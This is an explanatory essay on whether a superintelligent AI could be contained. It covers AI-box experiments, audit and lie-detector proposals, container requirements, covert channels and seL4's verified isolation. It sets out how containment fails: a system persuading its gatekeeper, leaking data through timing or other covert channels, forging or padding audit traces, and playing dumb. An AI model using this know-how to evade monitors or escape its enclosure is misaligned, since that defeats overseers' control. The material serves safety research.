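# Containing a superintelligent system by careful engineering, and what must be known about its design

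## What containment means

Containment, in artificial intelligence, means limiting what a system can affect or learn outside an enclosure, whatever its goals. Some writers call it boxing or confinement. The enclosure consists of the hardware the system runs on, the software around it and the people who look after both. Most interest in containment concerns a machine that does not yet exist and would be far more capable than the people containing it. People disagree about whether careful engineering could contain such a machine, and how much the engineers would need to know about its workings before anyone could rely on the result.

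The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, used the word for a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, including computer security, judging people's motives, mathematics and chemistry. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), a philosophical paper on machines that design better machines, distinguishes two levels. An AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and an AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. A claim about containing an AI+ may therefore not hold for an AI++. Chalmers also defined intelligence by a system's outputs, so a superintelligence in this sense may or may not be conscious.

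In the United States, "superintelligence" has recently acquired a second meaning. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their own language, but left the existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?* In this usage, the term includes ordinary AI such as spam filters. Outside the agencies, it still typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December. The debate about containment concerns that hypothetical intellect.

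### Constraints inside the system and around it

Full containment would prevent harm whatever the system's goals were. The main alternative is alignment, which means making those goals acceptable so that nobody needs to contain the system. A fully aligned system could have an internet connection and a bank account.

Chalmers distinguished between internal and external constraints on an AI. Internal constraints concern the structure of the AI itself. Designers might limit its abilities, for instance by building a machine that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. Or they might shape its values, a word Chalmers used very broadly for goals, desires and preferences, while granting that such talk may be a sort of anthropomorphism. He considered giving the first advanced systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people had time to study each generation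 before the next arrived. External constraints concern the AI's relations with human beings, such as where it runs, what it can affect and who communicates with it. His chief example was to build AI inside a computer-simulated world and watch how it behaved there before giving it access to ours.

Containment is an external constraint that can be used with internal ones. Chalmers wanted protective measures even around systems designed to be benign, until someone had verified that they were.

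Bostrom cut the subject differently. He set capability control, which limits what an AI can do, against motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Katja Grace's reading-group summary of his chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, from 2014, gives the main methods of capability control:

- Boxing reduces the interaction between the AI and the outside world to a minimum.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its own interests, for example through a system of rewards.
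- Stunting limits its abilities, or the information it receives.
- Tripwires are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown when the system does something its developers have ruled out.

John Danaher, summarizing the same chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, adds that in Bostrom's view developers must have their methods in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

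The two schemes classify stunting differently. Bostrom counts it as capability control, but reducing a system's intellect is an internal constraint in Chalmers's terms. Bostrom's stunting also includes withholding information from the system. If containment covers what a system can learn as well as what it can affect, it includes all of boxing and the part of stunting that withholds information. It usually includes tripwires too, since most container designs have some.

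### A simple container

A contained AI might run on a computer in a locked room, with no network cable and no radio. The computer runs an ordinary operating system, and on top of that a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a separate computer and exposes only the imitation to the programs inside it. The AI runs inside this virtual machine. Questions are typed on a keyboard, and answers appear on a screen. A person called the gatekeeper reads the AI's output and could, if persuaded, release it.

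This is close to the arrangement that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described in 2002, in which sealed hardware has a single communications channel to the original programmers. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry by Bloom and Multicore, describes the same arrangement, with a "human liaison" as the gatekeeper. A system allowed only to answer questions is called an oracle. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed this case in *Thinking inside the box* (2012).

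A channel is a route by which information or influence crosses the enclosure. If the gatekeeper asks for a cheaper way to take the salt out of seawater, the question goes in through the keyboard, the virtual machine hands it to the AI, and text later appears on the screen. The gatekeeper then passes the text to an engineer or destroys it. The builders included the keyboard and screen as channels on purpose, but the equipment also creates channels as a side effect. For instance, a computer emits faint radio signals and takes longer over some questions than others. A channel that nobody meant to carry information is called a covert channel.

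*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) gives a more demanding specification for a container in which to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. An AGI is a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. The container must block unintended channels, including easily overlooked ones such as deleted files that remain readable in a disk's free space. It must also give researchers an accurate view of the system. Log files should record the computation that took place, and the AI should be unable to edit them. Researchers should be able to rerun a test on the same inputs and get the same result, and to restore the hardware to a pristine state afterwards. The paper separates the container from the policy it enforces. Developers must decide who may communicate with the system and by what means, and the right choice depends on how intelligent they think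 the system is.

### Three things a container might be for

Writers often call a system contained without saying which of three aims they mean.

One aim is to prevent unauthorised action, which means the system should be unable to change anything outside the enclosure without permission. In the locked room, it should be able to put text on the screen, but not open a network connection, rewrite the firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) or start a copy of itself on another machine.

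Containment can also mean stopping information from getting out, which can fail even when every unauthorised action has been prevented. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) shows the difference with an example from commercial computing, in which a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data. Lampson thought that computer scientists already knew well enough how to keep such a program away from files it had no right to read or modify. But the program could do its job, respect every restriction, and still pass the customer's data to its owner, for example by encoding a few bits of it in the size of the bill. The customer would generally have no evidence of the leak, whereas a program that does its job badly at least produces wrong outputs. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

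Lampson's customer worried about a secret getting out, but the gatekeeper of a boxed AI has more reason to worry about what the information could cause once it is outside. It could be instructions to another program, a persuasive falsehood, or a copy of the system, since a program is data and can leave by any route with enough capacity to carry it. An escape can therefore be both a leak and an unauthorised action, which may be why the two are easy to confuse. Answers are also information, so a container that let no information out would produce nothing. The realistic aim is that nothing leaves except what the gatekeeper meant to receive.

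The remaining aim is to stop information from getting in. Chalmers gave this equal standing with the others, requiring a sealed world to keep its inhabitants from learning about the people outside as well as from getting out. This aim is harder to picture because almost anything can carry such information. From the question about seawater, the system can learn that somebody outside uses English, lives within reach of a sea and is short of fresh water. The layout of the virtual machine reflects its designers' choices, and a capable enough system might draw conclusions from those too.

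The classic set-ups combine these aims in different ways. Yudkowsky's sealed hardware blocks direct action, leaves one channel open for information in both directions, and puts no limit on what the AI already knows. Lampson's confined program has to receive the customer's secrets to work on them, so only the outward flow of information matters. Chalmers's virtual world lets in as little information as possible, but its purpose is for people to observe what happens there, so information has to flow out.

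The gatekeeper complicates the sorting because a person can turn information into action. A system that does nothing but display text could still persuade the gatekeeper to connect the network cable. Because the enclosure as defined above includes its people, a gatekeeper persuaded to release the system is a breach in the enclosure, just as a flaw in the virtual machine would be.

### From confinement to sandboxes

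The debate began with ordinary computer programs rather than AI. Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote about computers that ran programs for people who did not trust one another. His three-page note listed ways a program could leak information and proposed rules for confining it. People later applied the idea to superhuman machines, largely outside universities. In March and July 2002 Yudkowsky ran the first two AI-box experiments, role-plays over text chat in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper for at least two hours. Under the rules he then wrote down, the AI won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decided to let it out; tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words did not count. Bloom and Multicore record five experiments by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, and the gatekeeper released the AI in many but not all of them. The transcripts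 of Yudkowsky's sessions remain private, and he described the results as strictly anecdotal evidence.

Academic work followed. Chalmers's 2010 paper judged a perfectly leakproof enclosure unattainable. The study of oracles appeared in 2012, Bostrom's book in 2014, and the engineering requirements of Babcock and colleagues in 2016. An argument from computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can decide, followed in 2021. By then containment was becoming ordinary engineering. AI companies now run models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with restricted inputs and outputs, when they test them and often when the models write and execute code for customers. These enclosures hold systems well short of superintelligence, and they sometimes fail. In 2026 several of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, gained access to the internet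 during a series of cyberattacks.

### Written programs and trained ones

During those decades, the kind of system to be contained changed. For most of the history of computing, people wrote the rules that programs followed. A chess program might contain a line that values a queen at nine pawns. Anyone with the source code, the text that the programmers wrote, can find that line and change the nine to an eight. Large programs of this kind are hard to understand and full of mistakes, but each rule is written somewhere in the source code.

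A trained chess program has no such line. Its designers specify a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations governed by millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They also specify a training procedure, which has the network play many games and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make winning more likely. After training, the network plays as though queens were valuable, but nobody chose the individual weights, so finding where and in what form it represents that value takes research.

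The architecture of such a system is the part that people designed: the layout of the network, its operations and the training procedure. The learned program is what the trained network computes, which the designers determine only indirectly, through training.

In 2010, Chalmers argued that people have less direct control over an AI produced by learning or evolution than over one they program directly. A programmer can control an AI's values by choosing its utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. The final state of a learned or evolved AI, he wrote, is not directly under human control. People can influence it only through the starting state, the learning algorithm and the course of the learning, for instance by rewarding some actions and not others.

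Much of the older writing on AI boxes pictured the AI as a program written in source code. In his rules for the AI-box role-play, Yudkowsky covers the case where the gatekeeper says he is examining the AI's source code, and assumes the AI is advanced enough to rewrite that code. As late as 2016, Babcock and colleagues named the rules of the programming language as the baseline strategy for making an AGI act as programmed, and imagined an AGI that triggers a fault in its own code by thinking about a particular number.

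The leading systems of 2026 are trained networks. The same source code can run a network before training, when its output is noise, and after training, when it can write working software, so reading the code reveals little about what the system will do. The builders specified the architecture and can copy every weight, but they have to discover what the weights compute, either by testing the network or by examining its internal activity, which is called interpretability. The enclosure's software, such as a virtual machine, still consists mostly of explicit instructions that someone can read and check, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

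## The claim that a known design can be contained

Many arguments against boxing assume that the machine is opaque and that people outside can judge it only by its answers. Those who think containment could work reply that builders can choose a design whose reasoning they can inspect, and make that inspection part of the enclosure.

The fullest version of this case appeared in 2014 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, in comments that no longer show their author's name. Mark Friedenbach, a regular contributor at the time, probably wrote them. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a 2015 farewell post, takes a similar position on boxing, and one reply thanks "Mark" for explaining his reasoning.

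### The audit and the lie detector

A participant in the 2014 discussion worried that a superintelligent AI could play dumb until somebody released it. Friedenbach answered that people could look inside the machine. Another commenter objected that past a certain complexity they would not understand what they saw. Friedenbach replied that this does not follow. He argued that how hard a computation is to audit depends on the architecture, and that some designs would let people trace a line of thought and question the machine about it with manageable effort.

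He sketched such a design. The AI's framework is built from networks of statements, in which the probability of each statement depends on the others. Whenever the AI stores something in long-term memory, changes itself or acts, it has to hand over a trace, a record of the computation that led there. The auditor checks that each update follows from the data and that each choice serves the goal the AI claims to have. An electricity meter provides a second check, because hidden computation should use energy that the trace does not explain.

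A full trace would be far too long to read, so the auditor opens only a sample of its branches, and the AI must not be able to predict which. To choose them, the auditor can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of digits that changes completely if the file changes at all. The auditor computes the hash of the finished result and uses the digits to choose which branches to open. To steer the choice, the AI would have to keep producing new results until the digits selected the branches it wanted, and each attempt would use energy.

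A random sample is less likely to catch a small forgery than a large one. If a share *f* of the branches is false and the auditor opens *k* of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For an auditor who opens 1,000 branches, that chance is about 4 in 100,000 if 1% are false, but 999,999 in a million if one in a billion is false. Cryptographers can encode a record so that a single false step spoils much of it, and a few checks would then catch even a small forgery. But such checks establish only that the machine carried out the computation in the record, and somebody still has to work out what that computation was for.

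Friedenbach also gave a simpler version of the idea, that an accurate lie detector would be enough to make an AI boxable. *Deception detection machines*, a post that seems to be by the same writer, describes a hypothetical detector with a light that turns red if the AI falsifies or leaves out anything when explaining its answer. Theչance that it misses a lie is 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, and it practically never gives false alarms. The detector is in hardware beneath the AI, where the AI's program cannot reach the detector's input. It compresses the logs into a short description of what the AI was looking for, how it searched and what it found.

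These figures are assumptions, since nobody had built the device. The writer described it as a design with some parts written or prototyped, and withheld the details. He also accepted that the detector would work only for certain categories of AGI design, which is an important restriction. An advocate of the same kind of audit, perhaps the same person, advised builders elsewhere on the forum to avoid neural networks altogether and use structures that people can read.

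In its strongest form, the claim concerns machines designed from the start to be audited, which the leading systems of 2026 are not. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, expresses a similar hope for current systems and favours detectors that use a trained model's internal representations. Interpretability may not be able to deliver such detectors, because nobody designed those representations to be easy to audit.

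Another LessWrong commenter of the period thought containment would work even without a special design, provided people were careful enough. A team of a hundred could stop the AI after every step and spend a year reading its thoughts. Other people would watch the team in case the AI had won some of them over, and the AI itself would run inside several nested simulations. The commenter argued that a little human effort can make escape astronomically harder. Taken literally, the scheme is unworkable, because a processor carries out billions of steps a second and stopping for a year after each one would prevent it from completing even simple calculations. The principle behind it is sounder, since whoever runs the machine decides how fast it goes, how much of its activity to record and when to stop it, and the machine has no similar control over them. The commenter doubted that the first builders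 would use these advantages, especially in an arms race.

### Whether people could read what they recorded

The main objection to Friedenbach was that tools do not remove the limit on human understanding, because a person still has to make sense of what the software reports, however good it is. His critic asked him to imagine giving the lie detector to someone with an IQ of 60, who must then find out what someone with an IQ of 150 wants to hide. One reply in the thread was that every alternative strategy also depends on human understanding. That is true, and it counts against anyone who rejects containment on this ground while expecting people to check an AI's goals instead, but it does not make the audit any easier.

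A better reply starts from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. One commenter on *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* raised the case of a computer that produces a ten-million-page proof, which no person could read. Another pointed out that people only need to trust the program that checks the proof, which can be small and simple even when the program that found the proof is enormous. If audits worked like this, a person could supervise a far more intelligent machine without following its thinking.

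Proof checking works because an exact rule determines whether each step is allowed. A program might be able to check parts of an audit this way, such as whether a trace is authentic or whether a probability follows from the data given. But no comparable rule determines whether a plan is harmless. A reply to *Deception detection machines* gives the example of an AI that asks people to build a molecule that could be a medical nanobot or a dangerous virus. The AI might reason sincerely from "nanobots improve health" to the molecule, using a notion of health that no doctor would share. The detector would find no deception because the AI has not lied, and the reviewers would approve the molecule because they lack the expertise to judge its effects.

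The same discussion raised several other difficulties. A complete account of an answer might be so long that people would need another AI to interpret it. The goal that the detector extracts might contain clauses that make it look good but almost never take effect. Security researchers who audit ordinary source code usually miss some bugs, even when no programmer has tried to hide any. And the AI might do its honest work by an efficient method, report a wasteful one, and use the saved energy for something else. The poster replied that faking a log takes at least as much work as the log describes. This is true if every branch the auditor might open must be present and correct, but not if the AI can pad the record with steps that seem to take a lot of computation and actually take little.

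The farewell post offers a more general reason for optimism about human understanding. String theorists cannot picture eleven dimensions, but they reason about them successfully because mathematics lets people work out the consequences of models that defy intuition. The author argued that people could similarly reason in advance about how a superintelligence would behave. One commenter took the worry to be only that such a machine would understand people more efficiently than they understood it, not that it would be beyond human science. Unlike the objects physicists study, an AI that expects an inspection could also try to mislead the inspectors, as someone had pointed out in the 2014 thread.

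The AI's code is also harder to audit once the AI has rewritten it. Friedenbach's critic described a few million interacting threads (separate strands of a program), each running different code at its own pace on machines in different places. He asked what a complete trace of that would even mean, and thought the chances of understanding such a system by looking at pieces of its code were very low. Friedenbach's scheme partly addresses this by requiring a trace for self-modification, so the auditor would see why the AI made each change. But the reasons for a million separate changes would not explain how the resulting program works, and the auditor would have more to read after every round of self-improvement.

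### What Babcock and colleagues ask of a design

Babcock and colleagues were less hopeful. Their container is meant for an AGI that the researchers do not fully understand, and it should stay secure even if the AGI turns out to be significantly more intelligent than they expected. But the container still places requirements on the AGI's design.

The central requirement is that people be able to interpret the AGI's operation as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. A function is pure if its output depends only on its inputs and it changes nothing else. Squaring a number is pure, whereas reading the clock or writing to a disk is not. The container exists to prevent departures from this model. For instance, any randomness has to come from an explicit seed, a starting number that the researchers can record and reuse to repeat a test.

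The container should also support tripwires that the AGI can neither remove nor inspect in detail, even if it can otherwise examine itself. Experiments that share hardware must not be able to pass information to one another. In the paper's sample architecture, a mechanism that lets the AGI write new modules for itself is an escape route, because it lets the AGI run code of its choosing. No software available in 2016 met all the requirements, so the paper proposed layering several imperfect protections, with alarms that would let developers shut the system down before it got past them all.

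Like Babcock and colleagues, Friedenbach wanted a fixed framework beneath the AI and records of its computation that the AI could not falsify. Babcock and colleagues wanted the records so that they could rerun a computation exactly and find out where it went wrong, while Friedenbach wanted to use them to read the AI's intentions.

A trained network could satisfy the first requirement and fail the second. It produces the same output every time if the weights, input and random seed are the same and the hardware does its arithmetic in a fixed order. Researchers can also save every intermediate number, but the complete record consists of billions of numbers with no labels.

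### Six premises

Together these arguments show how much has to be true before knowledge of a design makes a superintelligence safe to contain and worth containing. The claim rests on six premises:

1. **The builders understand the enclosure.** If they do not, a channel may exist that nobody closed, and the system could use it however well they understand the system itself.
2. **They understand how the system works.** If they do not, audits yield records that nobody can interpret. The container may still hold, but it then has to hold without any help from knowledge of the system.
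3. **They can verify that the container holds.** Otherwise even a sound container gives nobody grounds for relying on it, and the first evidence of a flaw may be an escape.
4. **The system stays within the range of ability for which they verified the container.** If it does not, the guarantee covers a different machine. An estimate of how much energy a forged trace would cost, for example, no longer applies once the system finds a cheaper way to forge one.
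5. **They can let useful answers out safely.** If they cannot, they must either keep the answers in, which defeats the purpose, or let the system affect the world through the people who act on its advice.
6. **People will do the work.** If they will not, the other five could all be true of a container that nobody builds, or that somebody builds and then switches off.

The premises can partly make up for one another. Builders who had verified every wall of the enclosure would need to know less about the system inside. If they could reliably read the system's intentions, they might accept weaker walls, because they would have time to shut it down before it tried to escape. The case for layered protection relies on this, though the layers help less if they are all based on the same misunderstanding.

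Other premises are in tension, especially verification and willingness to do the work. Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by how much they burden the developer. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably reduce performance or convenience, and heavy ones severely hinder development or use. The proposals that might come with theoretical guarantees were heavy. They thought that research in 2016 neither needed nor was likely to adopt anything beyond light containment, and that light containment would probably not be enough for an AGI that had shown it could improve itself. They also warned that the first human-level system might come unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, so nobody would have thought to put it in a strong container.

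### Four kinds of knowledge

A "known design" can mean that people know the system's enclosure, its architecture, its learned program or the limits of its abilities. People can know a trained network's architecture without knowing its learned program or its limits, as GPT-3 shows.

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI described in a 2020 paper. It takes in up to 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its layout fits on a page. The model turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers and passes the lists through 96 layers of the same form. In each layer, an attention step lets each position draw on information from the positions before it, and a feed-forward step then transforms the list at each position separately.

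This description is enough to work out roughly how many weights the model has. In each layer, the attention step uses four square grids of weights, each 12,288 on a side. The feed-forward step widens the list to four times its length and narrows it again, which takes as many weights as eight such grids. Each layer therefore has 12 × 12,288², or about 1.81 billion, weights, and the 96 layers together have about 174 billion. The table that turns tokens into numbers brings the total close to 175 billion, the figure OpenAI gave.

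You can't tell from this calculation whether the model can add. OpenAI trained eight models with the same general layout, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and found out by testing them. After seeing a few worked examples, the largest got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions and about 9% of five-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion weights, got only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right. Someone who knew only the architecture could have told which model was bigger, but not how well either could add.

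Someone who had all 175 billion weights would still have to work out which of the model's multiplications do the adding and by what method, and then do the same for everything else the model learned from its training text.

A system may also be able to do things that nobody has thought to ask of it. In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google tested a later version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems. When they added a phrase telling the model to think step by step, its score rose from about 18% to about 79%, with no change to its weights. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, based on the prompts that people happened to try. To design a container, engineers need to know the most that the system could do.

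Architecture does set a few upper limits. GPT-3 cannot use text outside its 2,048-token context window, and it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. These are limits on memory and computation, and it is hard to derive a limit on skill from them.

In the comments on his farewell post, Friedenbach suggested that an AI might be able to speed up medicine and nanotechnology without understanding people, because nobody had programmed it for social intelligence. If programmers wrote each part of a system by hand, a missing part could be good evidence of a missing ability. The inference is much weaker for a model trained on vast amounts of human writing, which can pick up social skills that nobody set out to give it.

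Knowing how a model's enclosure works is separate from knowing how the model works. The servers that run GPT-3, the software that passes text in and out, and the staff who maintain them are the same whatever the weights compute. An engineer could understand every weight and still miss a fault in the virtual machine, or fully secure the building without knowing what the model can do.

### Which premise needs which knowledge

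The premises call for different combinations of the four:

| Premise | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|
| The builders understand the enclosure | The enclosure |
| They understand how the system works | The architecture and the learned program |
| They can verify that the container holds | The enclosure; also the architecture and the learned program, if the container relies on audits |
| The system stays within the verified range of ability | The limits of its abilities, and whether the architecture lets it change itself |
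| They can let useful answers out safely | The learned program and the limits of its abilities, except where people can check an answer independently |
| People will do the work | None of the four; this depends on cost, competition and who is in charge |

A published layout like GPT-3's gives only the architecture, which is not enough by itself to support any premise in the table. Someone who argues that engineers could contain a system because its design is known therefore also needs to describe the learned program, the system's abilities and the enclosure.

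One kind of container requires no knowledge of the system inside it. Suppose engineers seal a computer in a vault, let nothing out, and destroy the vault unopened a year later. If they know every way its contents can affect the outside world, including through heat, radio emissions and the current the computer draws, they don't need to know whether the system is GPT-3 or a superintelligence, because no system can use a channel that does not exist.

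The condition is hard to meet, however, because the engineers must know the enclosure completely. If they may have missed a channel, they are relying on the system not to find it, so the limits of its abilities matter again.

The obvious objection to the vault is that it is useless. Suppose the engineers therefore let the system answer one yes-or-no question a day, such as whether a new drug is safe. The vault has hardly changed, but a doctor will now act on the answer. Unless she can test the drug herself, she needs a reason to believe the system answered honestly, and she won't find one by studying the vault, however closely.

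## Sealing the channels out and proving the seal

A sealed vault can hold any system, however capable, if its builders have found every channel out. Lampson, who posed the confinement problem in 1973, doubted that they could. Computer scientists have since defined a perfect seal, and one group has proved that a small operating-system kernel comes close to one. But the proof applies to a model of a computer, and that model leaves out some known channels.

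### Lampson's rules

Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program. He considered this sufficient but quite impractical, because nearly every program depends on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that hands out files, memory and processor time. Even innocent-looking requests to the supervisor can carry a message. He therefore relaxed the rule to one he called transitivity, which lets a confined program call other programs but requires that any the customer does not trust be confined too. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer must trust it to guard every route by which data could leave.

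Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate and covert channels. A storage channel is anything the supervisor keeps that the confined program can change and an outsider can read, such as a file's contents or whether the file is in use. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. A program can create a covert channel by alternating between heavy computing and idling, which changes the machine's speed in a pattern that a neighbouring program can observe. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

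Lampson proposed masking legitimate and covert channels, which means that the customer decides what goes into them and the supervisor enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. The builders of a boxed AI could apply the same idea by releasing every answer exactly an hour after the question, so that the delay carried no information. But masking works only on channels that somebody has identified. Lampson listed the six examples he could think of, and wrote that in a system of even moderate complexity "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel".

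Masking can also be expensive, so he suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry as a cheaper alternative for customers who could accept some leakage. If engineers got a channel down to a tenth of a bit per second, or one yes-or-no signal every ten seconds, it would still carry about 3.15 million bits a year, or 394 kilobytes. That is enough for some 65,000 words of English or a fairly large computer program. A 256-bit encryption key would get out in 43 minutes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so copying them out would take nearly 900,000 years.

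A limit like this can therefore keep a large model from copying itself out, but it does little to stop it from sending a message. How much harm 394 kilobytes could do depends on who reads them and on the abilities of the system that writes them.

### What a perfect seal would mean

Noninterference is the exact version of the idea that nothing crosses a barrier. Computer scientists usually define it for a machine with two groups of users, High and Low, where nothing High does should be visible to Low. In a container, the AI is High and everyone outside is Low. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from both groups, let *purge*(*w*) be the same sequence with every High command deleted, and let *out*(*w*) be everything Low sees when the machine carries out *w*. The machine satisfies noninterference if, for every possible *w*,

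*out*(*w*) = *out*(*purge*(*w*)).

In other words, what people outside see is exactly what they would have seen if the AI had done nothing.

*Lecture 13, April 27* (2026), from a UC Davis course on computer security, gives an example that shows how strict noninterference is. A machine stores one bit for Heidi, who has High clearance, and one for Lara, who has Low clearance. Each can change only her own bit. The machine prints both bits at the start and after every command, but Lara can read only hers. Heidi gives two commands and Lara gives four, and Lara sees 0001111. Without Heidi's commands she would have seen 00111. Lara cannot work out what Heidi's commands were, so the machine meets a weaker standard called deducible security. It fails noninterference because Heidi's commands added two digits to what Lara sees. The weaker standard would not be enough for a container, because Heidi could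 send Lara a message by choosing how many digits to add.

The most important part of the definition is that it applies "for every possible *w*". Whatever an AI computes, its effect on the machine is some sequence of commands, and a proof of noninterference already covers that sequence. As with the sealed vault, the builders need to know the enclosure but not the AI's architecture or goals, and the guarantee still holds if the AI becomes more capable. The theorem that no program can judge every program is not an obstacle, because nobody has to judge whether the AI is safe.

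Strict noninterference would stop the AI from answering questions, so in practice engineers write a policy that lists who may send information to whom, and prove that no other information flows. The proof doesn't cover what the AI sends through the permitted channels.

Secure parts do not always make a secure whole, either. The same lecture describes two machines, cat and dog, that each publish one bit about how many secret messages they have handled. Neither bit alone reveals anything, because both values are possible whatever secrets came in. Once the machines are connected, they handle some of the same messages, and if their bits differ, an observer knows that at least one secret message has arrived from outside. A theorem in the lecture rules this out for systems without feedback, where information that has passed from one part to another never comes back. A box for asking an AI questions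 usually has feedback, because people read one answer before they write the next question. Other theorems cover some systems with feedback, but the engineers have to show that theirs meets the conditions.

### A kernel with a proof

The leading example of a verified barrier is seL4, a microkernel developed in Sydney. A microkernel is the innermost layer of an operating system, reduced to essentials such as deciding which program may use which memory and when each program runs. It does the job of Lampson's trusted supervisor.

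In July 2009 the researchers finished a proof that seL4's C source code meets its specification. The work took about 25 person-years for a program of fewer than 9,000 lines. A second proof, in 2011, established that programs can change only what they have permission to change. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues' paper *seL4* added the proof about information flow, which is a form of noninterference. That proof covers the 8,830 lines of C that made up the kernel at the time, and it took 51 person-months.

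They assumed that all the software running on the kernel is malicious after start-up, that its parts work together, and that it knows the code and configuration of the whole system, including the kernel. They also assumed that it may execute any instructions and make any request. The kernel divides the machine into partitions, each a set of programs and memory kept apart from the rest. A superintelligence confined to one partition would be another program of this kind.

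The proof compares pairs of machine states that look identical from partition *p* and from every partition permitted to send it information, but that may differ in any way elsewhere. It must show that if the machine runs for *n* steps from each state, the results still look identical from *p*, for every such pair and every *n*.

Murray and colleagues proved this for the specification, which is shorter and simpler than the C code, and relied on the earlier proof that the C code does only what the specification allows. But the property may not carry over to the code if the specification leaves choices open. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function whose specification allows it to return any integer. A programmer could write a version that returns a secret number and still satisfies the specification. Murray's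 team therefore had to remove every open choice in the specification that a program could observe, which took 23 of the 51 person-months.

The proof revealed several channels, including some that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For instance, the kernel destroys an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program might delete its own reference to find out whether another partition still had one. The team closed this channel by requiring that the system be set up with a spare copy of every reference that crosses a partition boundary. These copies stay in an inactive part of memory, so no program can delete the last reference.

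This partly answers Lampson's doubt. Within the proof's model of the machine, there is a rigorous way to find every channel, because a missed channel would leave a step that nobody could prove. His doubt still applies to whatever the model leaves out.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the seL4 kernel's verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code. This report comes from the organisation that promotes seL4, but it publishes the code and the proofs, so others can look for a counterexample.

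In August 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, extended the proofs to newer processors by completing the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm (Proofcraft 2026). Another company, Neutrality, is building a cloud-hosting platform on seL4 that is meant to come with a mathematical proof that customers' workloads are isolated from one another. Such a platform is closer to the conditions in which companies run AI models than the embedded devices in which engineers have often used seL4.

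### What the proof takes on trust

Every such proof starts from assumptions, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. The main ones are these:

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm) are correct | A mistake there could undermine code that the proof does cover |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A faulty or altered chip, or a stray cosmic ray, could change what is in memory |
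| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel could begin in a state that the proof does not describe |
| Devices with direct access to memory are absent or well behaved | A device could overwrite the kernel |
| The model of the hardware includes every relevant channel | Secrets could leave by a channel that the model omits |

The seL4 Foundation writes of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." There have been recent problems with the others too. The proofs assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixed a possible crash in cache management on older Arm processors. A later release, announced in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, focused on configurations and code that the proofs do not cover, and fixed a number of problems that Anthropic had reported.

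The firmware that starts a server runs before the kernel's start-up code. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (November 2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project on which most server firmware is based. Anthropic found the flaw with the help of an unreleased AI model. People had been able to inspect the code for 18 years, and the repair could take months to reach machines in use. A proof about the kernel would not have protected a machine that an attacker had taken over before the kernel started.

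Large AI models make these assumptions harder to meet. The 2013 proof is for a computer with a single processor and no devices that access memory directly. A model the size of GPT-3 does not fit on one ordinary graphics processor, so it runs on several, and these do access memory directly. Murray and colleagues thought that newer hardware, which checks such accesses, might let them relax the restriction, but someone would still have to verify the drivers and trust a lot of complicated hardware. Engineers could avoid much of this by enclosing a whole cluster of machines and using a small verified computer as the only way in or out. The proof would then cover only that computer, and the security of the rest of the enclosure would depend on its physical construction.

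### Timing and other physical channels

Time is the best-studied omission from the model. The seL4 verification "has no concept of time" (*Can We Prove Time Protection?*, 2019), so it cannot rule out leaks through timing. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. When one program runs, it changes what is in the caches, which affects how quickly the next program runs. The second program can learn something about the first from its own speed, even if the kernel prevents each from accessing the other's memory. In 2013 Murray and colleagues thought that nobody could fully prevent such channels on ordinary hardware, and that the best hope was to reduce their capacity.

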